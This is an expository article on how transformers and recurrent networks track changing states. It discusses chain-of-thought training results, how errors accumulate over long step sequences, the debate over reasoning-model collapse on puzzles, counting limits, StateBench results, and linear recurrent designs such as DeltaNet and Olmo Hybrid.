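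Letting a model write intermediate tokens doesn't remove this barrier if the model gets feedback only on its final answer. Abbe and colleagues extend their proof to this case. Early in training, the model has no useful steps to build on, so the feedback provides almost no information about what to write.

The barrier disappears when the training examples include suitable intermediate steps. For the rings, a model can start at one of the two points and write down each point it reaches until it finds the other point or returns to the start. To write each new step, it needs only the few tokens that give the current point and the link that leaves it. Transformers learned the task easily from such examples. For parity, each running result depends on only two tokens, the previous result and the next entry.

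These results apply to models that start from random weights. A language model trained on many worked solutions already writes sensible steps some of the time, and reinforcement learning can reward those steps. The proof therefore doesn't rule out reasoning models learning useful chains of steps from feedback on their answers.

Even with good examples, a model may learn to write a chain of a particular length instead of a general procedure. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on networks of 24 points in which the written path always had 6 steps, then tested it on networks of the same size that needed 12 steps. It was perfect on the training length but failed on the longer paths.

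A method called the inductive scratchpad fixed this. When the model writes a new state, it can use only the question and the latest state, and the positions are renumbered as if this were the first step, so step 12 looks just like step 2. With this change, the model also handled the longer paths. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55. On addition, they went from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format. These are large gains, but the models still failed on long enough inputs, and someone had to decide in advance what counts as a state.

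### A proof that training can find the steps

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a transformer to track a system that is as hard to track as the five cups. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for a problem that lies outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1. In the task, each line defines a variable as an update of another, such as *b* = *g*(*a*) and then *c* = *h*(*b*). The model is given the value of *a* and writes the values of *b*, *c* and so on.

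Training has two stages. The feedforward network first learns the effect of every update from chains with a single step. The attention layer then learns from two-step chains to find the current value and the line with the next update. How far this carries over to longer chains depends on the kind of update:

- On a dial with six positions, exactly one rotation takes the pointer from position 2 to position 5. In the experiments, a model trained on chains of 5 updates was nearly perfect on chains of up to 160.
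- When the model follows one ball under five cups, 24 of the 120 rearrangements take the ball from cup 2 to cup 5. A model trained on chains of 5 updates could handle only somewhat longer ones. The theorem likewise guarantees only a constant multiple of the training length.

Huang, Wen and colleagues explain the difference by how precisely attention learns to find the right line. If another rearrangement in the text happens to move the ball to the same cup, a model that reads the wrong line still gives the right answer. Training then puts less pressure on it to read only the right one. This does little harm on short chains, but longer texts contain more wrong lines, and together they can draw attention away from the right one. If a model gives a share *ε* of its attention to irrelevant lines on two-step chains, its share on chains of *L* updates is, apart from constants, at most about

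*L* / (*L* + 1/*ε*)

In a chain of 100 updates, about 9% of the attention goes to irrelevant lines when *ε* = 0.001, and half does when *ε* = 0.01.

The measured attention partly fits this account. In the cup task, attention to the correct line fell as chains got longer, while in the dial task it was fairly steady. But wrong lines that give the right answer are about as common in both experiments. A random rearrangement sends the ball to the right cup one time in five, and a random rotation sends the pointer to the right position one time in six. The frequency of these lines alone therefore can't explain why the dial model handled much longer chains. In the proof, the two kinds of update also lead to different weights in the feedforward network, which may matter more.

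Self-training can extend the shorter range. The researchers took the model trained on chains of 5 updates, had it write out solutions for chains of 10, and then trained it on those solutions. They repeated this for chains of 20 and 40. The final model did about as well on the cups as the other model did on the dial, up to 160 updates. Each round works because the model is accurate at twice its training length, so almost all of its solutions are correct. The proof shows this doubling can continue until the chain uses every available variable name.

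The guarantee covers a one-layer transformer with no position encoding and only part of its attention matrix trainable. The task format also helps, because each line names the variable it updates and the model can find the next line by that name. In a plain list of swaps, the model has to track its position in the list. The theorem is about accuracy at each step when all the previous values are correct. In use, a model relies on values it generated itself, and the chances of an error at each step add up, as in the bound by Liang and colleagues, though the experiments did test models on their own output.

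### When written proofs make accuracy worse

Writing out steps doesn't always help a model solve problems longer than those it was trained on. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that write a proof with models that answer directly. They built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Each statement comes with a formal proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned pretrained models on problems with proofs up to the median length and tested them on problems with longer proofs.

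The paper describes a set of problems by its depth, the number of proof steps, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. Its title compares broad, shallow sets to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette. On the two broad sets, models that wrote proofs usually did better, especially the larger models. On the two narrow sets, models that answered directly did better, by up to 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights.

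That gap was on pigeonhole puzzles, in which each pigeon can use only certain holes and the question is whether two pigeons must share one. Proofs for these puzzles can be exponentially long. Models that wrote them out generally made fewer wrong true-or-false judgments, but they often failed to finish and so gave no answer.

The kind of steps matters as well as their number. An efficient matching procedure can decide whether the pigeons fit without sharing, but the training proofs search through cases and include the dead ends. The other narrow set asks only whether a statement appears in a list of alternatives, which attention can check without written steps. These results are evidence against writing a long proof when a shorter method exists. They don't show that direct answers would work better for the five cups, where a fixed-depth transformer has no short method unless TC0 = NC1.

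Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off in a simpler task, which they could analyze mathematically. It consists of *B* separate chains of *D* symbols, and a one-layer transformer must decide whether one symbol leads to another. Some models answer directly, while others first list the symbols in a chain. The table shows how performance depends on the model's width *H*, the length of its vectors:

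| | Direct answer | Written list |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth the model can learn | proportional to *H* | proportional to √*H* |
| Greatest breadth the model can learn | proportional to *H*² | proportional to *H*² |
| Accuracy on distances longer than in training | falls as 1/*B*² | does not depend on *B* |

To handle chains twice as deep, a model that answers directly needs to be twice as wide, but one that writes the list needs to be four times as wide. In a long list, the symbol that decides the answer is only a small part of what attention averages. But direct answers depend on patterns specific to each chain, which may not hold at distances the model hasn't seen.

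The logic experiments used fixed formal proofs as training examples, whereas developers often use reinforcement learning to let reasoning models find their own steps. Such a model might learn to write less, or to stop an unproductive search. The questions also had only two possible answers, which makes it easier to be right without a valid method. The researchers found that some correct answers came with invalid proofs. For tasks that are both broad and deep, they think improving how models handle long texts is more feasible than relying on direct answers.

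## Long chains of steps: where the errors come from

A model that writes out its steps avoids the single-pass limit, but it can make a mistake at any step. If the task is long enough, even a low error rate per step makes a wrong final answer likely.

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that an error at one step doesn't affect the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake. It then completes *t* steps without an error with probability *p*^*t*. The horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level *s*:

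*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a step accuracy of 99% and a level of one half, the horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. The table gives approximate horizons for other values.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that single-step tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the horizon about ten times as long. The horizon is much shorter when high reliability is required. At 99.9% step accuracy, a model has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but a 99% chance of completing only about 10.

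Accumulated error is only one reason why a model might fail on a long task. Each possible cause should produce a different pattern:

| Cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Limited depth | The model fails when it answers at once and succeeds when it writes out its steps |
| Learned shortcut | Accuracy drops outside the lengths or formats in training, even if the task is easy in principle |
| Accumulated error | Single steps are nearly always right, and success declines as their number grows |
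| Retrieval from long text | Accuracy falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of updates stays the same |
| Output limit | The model stops early or runs out of room, and does better when it can answer in parts |

These causes can also combine. For example, a model may sometimes look up the wrong item in a long text, and those errors then accumulate.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total.

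The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but it doesn't fit a nearly perfect start. Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

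In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

### Errors that lead to more errors

As a conversation gets longer, it contains more text and usually more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

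Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. One possible reason is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

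Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Difficulty retrieving information from long text can't explain this difference, because the correct history and the one with errors were equally long.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards models for correct answers rather than likely continuations of the text. The other is that the test removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Simpler remedies had mixed results. Self-conditioning persisted in Gemma 3 models that had step-by-step reasoning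 in their history, and asking models to check their previous total did not fully solve the problem. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns.

The effect may also matter outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

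In another experiment, the researchers gave the model all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried couldn't add up more than six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are all from 2025, and Lee's room-swap test suggests that newer ones may do much better.

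The single-pass theorem doesn't explain the large gain from written reasoning, although limited depth would be expected to produce such a gain. Adding up a list is in TC0, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fixed-depth transformer that does it in one pass. Sinha and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had to multiply 2 × 2 matrices in order. This task is probably outside TC0, but models that answered directly failed with even two matrices, and the theorem can't explain failures on so short a product. More likely, the models had never learned to do these calculations in a single pass.

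### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a more dramatic failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
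- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line change sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek did at least as well as their reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were mostly well below their token limits. Giving them the solution method didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers concluded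 that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve planning problems.

In the Tower of Hanoi, accumulated errors alone would make accuracy collapse suddenly as disks are added. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of an error-free solution.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% step accuracy | Success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
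| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning contained almost no correct solutions for eight or more disks, which is roughly what a step accuracy of 99% predicts. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the collapse to accumulated error. They argue that because the models follow the right plan for many moves before failing, the models must know the plan. But accumulated error doesn't explain why models would write less when a puzzle gets harder.

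### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Alex Lawsen, with the language model Claude Opus, 2025) argues that models have some awareness of their output limits and may have given the shorter responses because full answers wouldn't fit. It adds that the automatic scoring counted some impossible puzzles as failures. According to *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), the comment also reports that the same models can write a short program that prints the whole solution, which suggests that they knew the method and lacked only a tool to run it.

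The output limit can explain failures only on the largest towers. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens and the one for 13 disks about 82,000. Claude and DeepSeek had up to 64,000 tokens, but they failed on towers with far fewer than 13 disks.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether answer length explains the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only the next few moves, gave the model the resulting position, and asked again, so that each answer could be short. Success still fell as they added disks, and the model had serious trouble from about eight. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at four disks. The pair seldom broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

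The study tested one model, with only ten attempts per puzzle size. Shorter answers don't reduce the total number of moves, so errors can still accumulate. A model that starts in the middle of the puzzle must also work out how far it has got. The experiment shows that the output limit was not the only cause, but it doesn't show what else was responsible.

The objection about impossible puzzles is stronger. River Crossing has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or if

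number of pairs ≤ 2 × (boat capacity) − 1

Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in every version of the puzzle with more than three pairs, which made the versions with six or more pairs impossible to solve. They have since limited this puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They also tested whether giving models the method helps them solve Checker Jumping.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings, but they follow a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although the solutions are far shorter. These puzzles have very few valid ways forward, so the hard part is finding the solution, not carrying it out. Accumulated error can't explain this result, which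 also shows that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

### Single steps in isolation

If most errors come from a model's own earlier mistakes and the growing text, starting afresh at every step should help. Pushkin and Abbé tried this on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They put the best strategy in the prompt, showed the model only the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. They tested four reasoning models without tools, running o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting.

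Asking for one step at a time usually worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on the larger puzzles when it could complete several steps per response. However, a model given only the current position can't detect an earlier mistake, so a single error is enough to ruin the solution.

Whether errors matter in a long chain of steps depends on how they are distributed. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. If the errors are independent, taking the majority of 15 answers reduces an 8% error rate to about one in 150,000. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a similar method in 2025 to complete a million steps without an error.

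In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few of them the models were wrong more than half the time. On those steps, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The horizon formula also fails here because it assumes all steps are equally hard. Suppose a model gets 194 of 195 steps right 99.99% of the time, but the remaining one only 20% of the time. The formula predicts a 44% success rate from the average step accuracy of 99.6%, but the true rate is just under 20%.

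The hard steps differed from model to model, so they probably reflect what each model had learned, not a limit that all transformers share. The typical mistake was miscounting a long row of same-colored checkers. In Pushkin and Abbé's examples, o4-mini tends to drop a red checker and GPT-5.2 tends to add a blue one. Huang and colleagues found that small transformers also have trouble copying strings with repeated tokens. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each checker its own label, but did not test this.

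Their own remedy gives the model a little more context. It first asks for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight steps, some of the time starting one position earlier, and takes a vote on the disputed step. The table shows how often o4-mini solved Checker Jumping:

| Checkers per color | Moves | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
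|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The extra context can make a hard step easy. With 15 checkers per color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. But LEAD uses a lot of computation. With 13 checkers per color, it used about 7 million tokens per solution with o4-mini, 15 times as many as isolated steps without voting.

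### Counting repeated letters

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) uses an even simpler task. The prompt contains a list such as "a, a, a, a", and the model must reply with only the number of items. The test starts with 16 lists of about 32 items. If the average error is less than 5% of the length, the lists get longer. Otherwise, the test narrows down the length at which the model fails. Dai and Fan call this limit the counting capacity.

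With tools turned off, all 126 language-model versions tested lost count far below the text length their developers advertise. Usually, a model counted accurately up to a point and then abruptly jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. For several models, the limit changed with the letter or separator used.

Dai and Fan also examined the internal vectors of Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items. They found a direction along which the value rose steadily with the count. This pattern disappeared at the length where the answers became wrong. When they replaced the middle-layer vectors of the list items with vectors from a list of another length, the model's answer changed, so it was probably using the information in these vectors to count.

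A learned shortcut with a limited range fits these results best. Accumulated error would make the answers drift away from the true count instead of jumping. The output limit doesn't matter here because the answer is a single number, and the single-pass theorem doesn't rule out counting, which is in TC0. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on the light-switch task failed in a similar way, on counts that were rare in their training data.

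Reasoning versions of the models often wrote several times as much as ordinary versions without counting much further. The list is still in the prompt, so a model that has lost count could copy the list out with a number beside each item. Dai and Fan therefore go too far in concluding that more computation can't recover a lost count. The result shows that these models did not reliably use their written steps in this way. Finding one's place among identical letters is also unusually hard, so this test may understate how well models track items they can tell apart.

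### Frontier models on StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tests four models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each had to write out the final value of every variable. They did well on the write-once and overwrite levels, but on the solvable and general levels their accuracy fell to chance once the problems reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. That is roughly 400 to 4,000 updates, judging by the usual length of an update in StateBench.

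Each problem in the test comes in four versions, one per level, with the same number of variables and the assignments in the same places, so the levels can be compared directly. A model that can find a variable's latest value in the overwrite version has no general difficulty with texts of that length. In the two harder versions, a value can depend on a chain of thousands of earlier ones, and one wrong lookup or calculation anywhere in the chain can make the result wrong. Accumulated error therefore explains the difference between the levels better than a simple failure of retrieval does, although faulty retrieval may cause some of the individual errors.

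Limited depth is a plausible cause only if the models answered without writing out the updates. The paper does not report how much reasoning the models were allowed or whether they had tools. Even if they answered directly, the single-pass theorem wouldn't explain their failure at the solvable level, because an idealized transformer of fixed depth can handle that level at any length.

The settings probably matter a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly on all of Lee's lists of 1,000 room swaps without tools. The two tests differ in other ways, but this result means that Claude's failure in the other test can't come from a fixed limit on the number of updates it can track.

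Wording may also contribute to the errors. The same paper finds that smaller open models do much better when a problem looks like one from RULER, an existing test that uses long texts, than when the same updates appear as spreadsheet instructions. A method that really tracked the variables would depend less on how the text describes them.

### Is there a fixed horizon?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the transformer design itself limits how long a model can track an exact state, even when it writes out its reasoning. They put the limit at 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model, and recommend that models hand longer tasks to a tool.

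Their horizon comes from a version of the formula in which the error rate grows with every step. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each step so far. The chance of completing *m* steps is then at most

exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001 × *m*(*m* + 1)/2)

If the error rate grows along the chain, the probability of getting every step right falls to one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, that would take 34 steps. The curve with a growing error rate fits GPT-4o's results well, and Sinha and colleagues also observed a growing error rate. But the fit only describes how often the model failed, so it isn't evidence that the failures were unavoidable.

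Guo and colleagues rely on a theorem that limits the number of different states a transformer can track. It assumes that each attention head can make good use of only about √*L* positions in a text of length *L*. With unofficial estimates of GPT-4o's design, the limit is about 2^11,275. Their example, with 16 objects and 50 steps, has about 2^2,212 possible histories, which they acknowledge is far below the limit. The model needs to distinguish even fewer states, because the next step depends only on the current arrangement of the objects, and there are about 2^44 arrangements. The theorem therefore permits the task it is supposed to rule out.

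One explanation for the errors is that attention is a bottleneck, because the 44 bits that describe an arrangement must pass through it at every step. But a model that writes down each arrangement can copy it from the line above, one object at a time, and change only the two objects that trade places. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for written steps is idealized, but it has no limit on the number of steps it can track.

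Guo and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions. Its accuracy rose by only 3.2 percentage points, which they interpret as a limit of the architecture. They acknowledge that they can't tell from one model and 5,000 examples whether the problem was a lack of capacity or a lack of data. Li, Guo and Andreas trained much smaller transformers on about a million sequences, and these learned to track 100 rearrangements, which suggests that the amount of data matters.

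The tests also measure more than state tracking. In the main one, the model has to find the shortest list of swaps that turns one arrangement into another, rather than follow a given list. When the researchers sorted failed attempts by type, 21% had stopped too early and 11% had gone in circles. They also found that different models tend to fail on the same problems, and take this as evidence of a shared architectural limit. But some problems are harder than others for reasons unrelated to architecture, which could also explain the shared failures.

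The horizon of 19 to 31 steps therefore applies to GPT-4o and similar models on particular tasks and is not a limit on transformers. The case for tools doesn't depend on such a limit, since the models in the main comparison scored 86% to 94% with a tool and 24% to 42% without one. But the tool was an exact solver that found the shortest list of swaps, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a model would gain if it planned the solution itself and used the tool only to track the state.

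## Architectures and tools that carry the state

A model that can't work out the final arrangement of the cups in a single pass has to store the current arrangement between updates. A chain of thought stores it in the text. Designers can also build a network that carries a state from token to token, run the same layers many times, or have an ordinary program track the state.

### Linear recurrent networks

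A linear recurrent network keeps a list or table of numbers, the state *h*, and updates it at every token *x*:

new *h* = *A* × (old *h*) + *B* × *x*

The transition matrix *A* changes the old state, and the second term adds new information. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM also apply a nonlinear function to the state at every update, which forces a computer to process the tokens in order. Without that function, a computer can combine neighboring updates in pairs before it knows the state, as it can with the cups. This makes training on long texts much faster.

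The design looks ideal for state tracking, but Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known versions, S4 and Mamba, have the same limit as transformers. With a fixed number of layers and log precision, they can solve only problems in TC0. Writing out the state after three tokens shows why:

*h*₃ = *A*₃*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *A*₃*B*₂*x*₂ + *B*₃*x*₃

The hard part of processing a long text is multiplying many transition matrices. S4 uses the same matrix for every token, so the product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrix depends on the token, but it is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. The product then splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product. The order of the matrices doesn't affect the product in either model, but the order of swaps does affect where the cups end up.

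Merrill and colleagues tested this on three update systems. Each has 60 elements, so they differ in structure but not in size:

- Z60 is a counter that returns to zero after 60 steps.
- A4 × Z5 combines the 12 even rearrangements of four cups with a counter of length five. Order matters, but the system is solvable.
- A5, the even rearrangements of five cups, is not solvable.

"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" reports, for each list length, the smallest number of layers that got more than 90% of the test lists entirely right. A simple nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer at every length, as did IDS4, a modified S4 with a full matrix that depends on the token. For the groups A4 × Z5 and A5, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than transformers.

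The theorem predicts this result for A5 but not for A4 × Z5, which fixed-depth circuits can solve. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether the models were unable to express a solution or failed to learn one. For transformers, a failure to learn now looks more likely, because an idealized transformer can handle any solvable system.

### Flips and swaps as matrices

A network can store the state of a light switch as a number, 1 for "on" and −1 for "off", and multiply it by −1 at every flip. Mamba normally can't do this because it multiplies its state by factors between 0 and 1. If it uses the same factor at every flip, the state moves steadily toward one value instead of alternating. After enough flips, the states for odd and even numbers of flips are too close for a computer to distinguish.

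Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix multiplies some particular vector. If every transition matrix has only positive or zero eigenvalues, a linear recurrent network with finite precision can't compute parity at every length. The remedy is to replace each factor *s* with 2*s* − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. With this change, Mamba's parity score on lists of up to 256 entries rose from chance to perfect, although it had trained on lists of at most 40.

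Swaps need a matrix that isn't diagonal. A network called DeltaNet uses

*A* = *I* − *β* *k* *k*ᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *k* is a unit vector that the network computes from the token. When *β* is 1, the matrix erases the part of the state that points along *k*. When *β* is 2, it reverses that part. The original DeltaNet kept *β* between 0 and 1, and Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to 2.

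To swap entries *i* and *j*, the network sets *β* to 2 and *k* to (*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ)/√2, where *e*ᵢ has a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that the numbers 1 to 5 stand for the red, blue, green, yellow and white balls, so the starting state is (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). For "swap cups 1 and 2":

1. The vector *k* is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2.
2. Its dot product with the state is (1 − 2)/√2 = −1/√2.
3. The layer subtracts 2 × (−1/√2) × *k*, which is (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0).
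4. The new state is (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), with the blue ball under cup 1 and the red ball under cup 2.

One layer can therefore track any number of swaps without writing out intermediate steps. This is consistent with the limit on fixed-depth transformers, because the chain of matrix products gets longer with the text.

In the experiments, one layer with the wider range fully learned lists of swaps, while five layers with the original range worked only on lists slightly longer than those in training. But when each token could be any of the 120 rearrangements, all the models failed on lists of fewer than 30. Some rearrangements take four swaps, but DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let a five-layer model handle up to about 50 rearrangements.

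In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) let the network make several reflections per token. With *n* reflections, one layer can apply any rearrangement that moves up to *n* + 1 objects, but the computation needed for the recurrence grows in proportion to *n*. They trained models on lists of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on lists of up to 512. As the theory predicts, three cups needed two reflections and five cups needed four.

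Two reflections were enough for both four cups and A5, which were expected to need three and four. This works because the rearrangements of four cups correspond to the rotations of a cube, those in A5 correspond to the rotations of a dodecahedron, and two reflections make a rotation. In a model trained on four cups, Siems and colleagues found an attention-like head that combined two reflections into a rotation. Both of its *β* values were close to 2 and its *k* vectors lay almost entirely in three dimensions, so the model had apparently learned this exact geometric method.

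Adding layers was a poor substitute for adding reflections per token. Siems and colleagues prove that two layers with one reflection per token can track three cups, but the two-layer models they trained did badly. Even five-layer models failed to learn to track four cups.

Negative eigenvalues are also not strictly necessary. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a network that has only nonnegative eigenvalues but computes parity, because rounding makes its state alternate. The paper attributes the conflict with the theorem by Grazzi and colleagues to their assumption of exact multiplication. The construction shows that eigenvalues alone can't establish what a network is unable to track, but it relies on a specially chosen number format, so it doesn't show that trained models exploit rounding.

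### Olmo Hybrid

A recurrent state has a fixed size and can't hold all of a long text, so recurrent networks have trouble copying text or looking up details. Attention can look back at any earlier token. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues tested this combination against a closely matched transformer, Olmo 3 7B. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The researchers replaced these with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also let its whole state fade, and allowed negative eigenvalues. Three other hybrids, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use similar layers without negative eigenvalues. The new layers also use less memory during text generation. Each stores about 1 megabyte, compared with 16 for a layer of windowed attention and up to 512 for one of full attention over 32,000 tokens.

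Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 have almost the same number of weights, and both trained on about 6 trillion tokens with similar settings. Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to predict web text as well as Olmo 3, and 49% fewer to match its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At the end of this first stage of training, Olmo Hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but behind in code (17.1 against 19.6). After the second stage, it was ahead in all five main areas but remained slightly behind on two further tests, one of coding and one of mathematics.

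The table shows scores on RULER, which tests models on long texts. To prepare the models for such texts, Merrill and colleagues either rescaled the position encoding, as in Olmo 3, or removed it.

| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3, rescaled | Olmo Hybrid, rescaled | Olmo Hybrid, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

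With the same preparation, the hybrid gained 6 points at 64,000 tokens. The larger 14-point gain comes partly from removing the position encoding, and the comparison did not include a version of Olmo 3 with that change.

It is unclear how much of Olmo Hybrid's advantage comes from state tracking, since questions about general knowledge rarely require it. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They also give a theoretical argument that a more expressive network can learn unrelated tasks more efficiently. To isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues, Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion weights with and without them. The two versions did about equally well on standard tests, but the one with negative eigenvalues predicted code and mathematical text better. Most of Olmo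 Hybrid's advantage may therefore come from other properties of recurrent layers.

### Recurrent and hybrid models on StateBench

The advantage of recurrence is clearer when models are trained on the task itself. The StateBench experiment in which small transformers failed on longer lists also included Gated DeltaNet and hybrid models of the same size. The Gated DeltaNet models were perfect on the write-once, overwrite and solvable levels, even on lists 250 times as long as any in training, and the hybrids were nearly perfect.

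At the general level, which includes swaps, the Gated DeltaNet models learned the training lengths perfectly. Those with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while those without failed on lists any longer than that used in training. The hybrids showed a similar difference. But at the solvable level, models without negative eigenvalues did as well as those with them, which is surprising because many researchers believed such networks couldn't even compute parity.

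After ordinary pretraining, by contrast, Olmo Hybrid 7B scored at chance on the general level at every length, as did Olmo 3 7B and several smaller models. The StateBench paper reports each model's best result over six ways of writing the problems, so an unlucky choice of format can't explain these scores. Even on the overwrite level, the 7B models reached only about 90%. Olmo Hybrid's layers can represent swaps, but training on ordinary text evidently did not teach the model to use that ability for this task.

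### Nonlinear recurrence

A nonlinear recurrent network can carry out any finite system of updates with one layer, but it is slow to train. Such networks have also been worse language models. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *M²RNN* that this is mainly because the networks' state is small, usually a single vector. They built a nonlinear network whose state is a matrix, as in modern linear recurrent networks.

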